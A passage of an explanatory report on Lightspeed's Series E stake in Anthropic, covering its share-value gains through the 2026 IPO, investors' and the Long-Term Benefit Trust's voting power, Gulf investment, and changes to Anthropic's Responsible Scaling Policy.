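Reuters and CNBC agree less closely on Menlo Ventures. Reuters put Menlo's stake at about 1.5%, worth more than $20 billion and clearly smaller than Lightspeed's, while CNBC valued each firm's stake at about $25 billion. At least one of these figures must be imprecise, and the $25 billion for Lightspeed is best read as an approximation.

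### How much came from the Series E

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold from the Series E to the IPO, from $61.5 billion to about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. The Series E shares gained less because of dilution. Notable Capital, which very probably bought some of them, reportedly saw their value rise about 15-fold.

Dividing each pre-money valuation by the previous post-money one removes this effect:

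| Period | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Rise in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Series E to Series F | 170 ÷ 61.5 | 2.76-fold |
| Series F to Series G | 350 ÷ 183 | 1.91-fold |
| Series G to Series H | 900 ÷ 380 | 2.37-fold |
| Series H to IPO | about 1,376 ÷ 965 | 1.43-fold |

Multiplied together, these give a rise of about 18-fold. This is probably too high, because it assumes that Anthropic issued new shares only in these funding rounds. Companies like Anthropic also give shares and options to employees, and Amazon's convertible notes became shares too. Such shares raise the valuation without raising the price per share. If the rise were 15-fold, the fully diluted share count would have grown by about 62% in twenty months. The funding rounds and the IPO account for growth of 36%, so other shares would have added about 19% on top of that, which is plausible for a company that was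 hiring fast and had billions of dollars in convertible notes.

If Lightspeed invested $1 billion in the Series E, as Bloomberg reported, the shares it bought were worth $15 billion to $18 billion at the IPO price, or 60% to 70% of its $25 billion stake. If it invested $700 million, which is also consistent with the evidence from March 2025, they were worth $10.5 billion to $12.5 billion.

The $1 billion figure can be checked against Lightspeed's remaining shares. Lightspeed would have spent another $2 billion to $2.5 billion on them, and they would be worth $7 billion to $10 billion, roughly three to five times what it paid. Series F shares rose at most 6.5-fold by the IPO and later ones rose less, so a mixture of the two could produce such a gain. The small Series D investment would raise the average, since its shares had already tripled by March 2025 and every dollar in it had become at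 least $45 by the IPO. The reported sums are consistent with an investment of about $1 billion but cannot confirm it. Lightspeed also planned to buy shares in the IPO, 钛媒体 reported on 18 November. Any such shares would have gained nothing at the $83 price, and if CNBC counted them, the earlier purchases made up less of the $25 billion.

### Selling and holding

A venture firm's backers may wait ten years or more to receive their gains in cash. Dina reported that in August 2026, three months before the IPO, Lightspeed was seeking $600 million for a continuation fund that would hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies. A continuation fund takes over investments from an older fund managed by the same firm. New investors supply cash, and the older fund's backers can usually either take that cash or move into the new fund.

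Lightspeed was therefore on both sides of the sale, since it would manage money for the old fund's backers, who would want a high price, and the new fund's investors, who would want a low one. Anyone who sold Anthropic shares at the Series H price would have missed a rise of up to 43% by the IPO. But even if the new fund had spent all $600 million on Anthropic shares, it would have bought only a few per cent of Lightspeed's holding.

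Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the IPO, for just under $2 billion. Even if Lightspeed had been the only seller, it would have kept more than 90% of its stake.

The value of that stake has since swung by billions of dollars. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed the next day at $88.91. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, below the IPO price, before recovering to $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached a record $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading, as 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市以来新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported. If Lightspeed still had about 300 million shares, they were worth about $22 billion at the November low and $34 billion at $114.44.

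## Safety claims and investors' power over Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Lightspeed gave a commercial reason to value Anthropic's safety work when it announced its investment in March 2025. Mhatre and colleagues argued that a business will build AI into its operations only if the model is reliable, secure and interpretable, however well it scores on benchmarks. On this view, research on interpretability and alignment makes Claude easier to sell and Anthropic more valuable.

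The argument works well for failures that hurt the customer. A bank loses money if an AI agent misreads a payment instruction or leaks account data, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

It works less well for risks to people who are not customers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Suppose a safeguard costs Anthropic $100 million a year in lost sales and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage a year, ten times what it costs. But if Anthropic's customers would suffer only 1% of that damage, the safeguard is worth $10 million a year to them, and a company that adopted only the safety measures its customers would pay for would reject it.

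Lawsuits, regulation and the fear of scandal narrow this gap, and some research helps with both kinds of risk. For example, a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users would be useful to a bank and to everyone else. Still, Mhatre and colleagues did not discuss catastrophic risks, and some investors may see Anthropic's mission as a cost. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, particularly if that status returned to the news, as it arguably had during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

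### Anthropic's case for raising capital

Anthropic set out its argument for needing investors in a March 2023 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It said that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need access to the most capable models, which are very expensive to train. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because research meant to make AI safer could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

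Critics think Anthropic has handled that trade-off badly. Jaan Tallinn, who led the Series A, told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that it was also "proliferation". Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued on the forum LessWrong in 2025 that Dario Amodei had privately said Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company later pushed it. If they are right, a round like the Series E does harm even when it funds some safety research, because it also strengthens a competitor that other developers must then try to beat.

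Anthropic's pitches to investors support part of this objection. In 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. The 2026 S-1 contains a similar argument, according to Mowshowitz. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

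Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. They have done so at least once, after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year.

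The disagreement is largely about what would happen without Anthropic. DeepSeek's R1, released while Anthropic was negotiating the Series E, is evidence that other developers would have kept building frontier models. But Anthropic's case for doing research on frontier models does not by itself justify selling them as fast as possible. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. Holding back a model became harder once Anthropic needed revenue from each one to help fund the next.

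Investors can also add to the pressure to release products, even without votes. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but OpenAI depended on its staff and its investors' money. Anthropic was in a similar position in March 2025, when its operating losses meant it would soon need another funding round.

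### Was the investment a vote for safety?

Lightspeed's other investments suggest that it was mainly betting on leading AI developers. In June 2023, before it owned any Anthropic shares, it led the first funding round of Mistral, a French developer that gives away some of its models for anyone to run and modify. xAI named Lightspeed among the investors in its $6 billion round of December 2024, before xAI had published a safety framework. Lightspeed also has a stake in OpenAI.

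Mhatre and colleagues gave several reasons for Lightspeed's investment. They expected the most capable models to bring in most of AI's value, and they praised the experience of Anthropic's founders and the quality of its products. They also said that Anthropic's commitment to safety and interpretability set it apart from its competitors. Lightspeed may well have believed this, since it invested far more in Anthropic than it would have needed to if the safety claim were only for show. But it also invested in xAI, which shows that it did not require a strong safety record.

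Whatever its motives, Lightspeed probably made little difference by investing, because demand for the round was strong enough that other investors could have replaced much of its money. For the same reason, Lightspeed alone deserves little blame for anything the round added to the AI race.

### What the Series E investors could vote on

Lightspeed gained little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created one board seat at its 2023 Series C for investors in that round and later ones to fill together. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital held the seat, and still held it in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous LessWrong author loops (2026). Lightspeed therefore gained at most a share of the vote on a seat that another firm's partner already held.

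When they announced the round, neither Lightspeed nor Anthropic mentioned a board observer, who attends meetings without voting. The omission does not rule one out, because companies usually grant observer rights in an investors' rights agreement. Anthropic's agreement was private until the company filed it in October 2026 as one of 33 exhibits to its S-1, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

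In March 2025, the investors' director had more power than her single vote gave her. Under the company's charter at the time, some decisions, specified in the investors' rights agreement, could require either her approval or that of at least 61% of the directors. Anthropic had added this rule after September 2023, possibly as part of the Series D or the Series E, and loops reports that it was gone by October 2026.

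The 61% threshold mattered because of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. From November 2024 the trust could choose three of the five directors, or 60%, which was just too few to approve those decisions alone.

In practice the trust had even less influence when the Series E closed, because it had appointed only one director, Jay Kreps, although it could have appointed two more.

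### How shareholders could overrule the trust

The trust's independence also depended on how easily shareholders could change its powers. Anthropic's outside lawyers described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change them. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

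He then obtained the charter and published the voting thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. There were two ways to reach the required majority, and both became harder in November 2025:

| Votes needed to change the trust's powers in the charter | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way, all three groups must agree: | | |
| Founders' voting shares | Majority | 75% |
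| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Second way: all voting shares together | 75% | 85% |

At least 75% of the board also had to agree, so the trust could block a change once it had filled its three seats.

If Lightspeed's Series E shares carried votes, as a venture firm's preferred stock normally does, they were part of the "other voting preferred stock", and Lightspeed could help to approve or block a change. But investors could not use the first way without the founders, and after November 2025 they probably could not use the second either, because it required an 85% majority. The seven founders held about 240 million shares each in 2026, together roughly a fifth of the voting shares before the IPO, which was enough to block that majority.

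These thresholds did not settle Stein-Perlman's doubts, because a separate trust agreement also gave Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders the power to enforce the trust's terms. That agreement was still secret on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 four days later.

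### Control after the IPO

The IPO replaced the investors' separate vote with a new structure. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock and mentions no separate vote for preferred stock. Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company goes public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
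| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

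The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the trust elects the other four, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had no extra voting power before the IPO and wanted it partly as protection from outside shareholders.

If there are about 9 billion Class A shares, the founders hold a little under a fifth of them, and their single Class F share raises their portion of the general vote from that fraction to about 59%. The 9 billion figure is a rough estimate based on the total share count and the large non-voting stakes. If Lightspeed's roughly 300 million shares are Class A, they carry about 1.7% of the general vote and cannot change the result when the founders agree with one another.

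Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Outside shareholders could then decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

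Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely" and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. The S-1's cover page only partly supports the first claim. The founders control the general vote, but the trust can choose and remove a majority of the directors, who oversee the chief executive. In practice the founders may still have the upper hand, because the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

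His second claim is plausible. The cover page confirms that employees have their own class of voting stock, but it does not list overruling the trust among the matters they can vote on. Popular AI says the employees' vote covers "specified protections", which could include the trust's powers. On Mowshowitz's reading, outside investors can no longer help overrule the trust.

Mowshowitz also writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this view. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, had left in 2024. The trust's independence from management is also open to question, because the former judge Mariano-Florentino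 Cuéllar left it in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

### Money from the Gulf states

Anthropic's need for capital also changed which investors it would accept. When FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. An Abu Dhabi state investor still bought about $500 million of the shares. The reported talks with MGX, another Abu Dhabi investor, came a year later.

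In July 2025 Wired published a message from Amodei telling staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

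Amodei was willing to take money from these governments but still opposed building large data centres in their countries, because that could give them control over powerful AI. He also conceded that investors could gain "soft power" if Anthropic hoped for more money from them in later rounds, and proposed refusing any demands they made on that basis. His concession also applies to other investors, including Lightspeed, which co-led the next round, the Series F. In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among that round's significant investors, but did not say how much it had invested.

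### Changes to Anthropic's safety commitments

Anthropic has weakened some of its safety commitments since the Series E. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered some employees who might try to steal a model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change.

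Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its S-1, where it is willing to bring in outside evaluators by itself but will slow its frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

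Anthropic's wording to investors has changed too, though this is weaker evidence. In the Series E announcement, Anthropic listed mechanistic interpretability and alignment research among its uses for the money. Zinner reports that for the IPO it listed "general corporate purposes", including compute and infrastructure. This is standard language in a prospectus and does not mean that Anthropic stopped paying for safety research. Mowshowitz thinks that in the S-1 Anthropic also plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lichtenberg notes, however, that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

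None of these sources links a change to the Series E or to a demand from Lightspeed. The February 2026 change came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its $30 billion Series G, but the timing alone does not show that investors asked for it. In explaining the change, Kaplan pointed to competition with other developers, and the Series E helped Anthropic compete.
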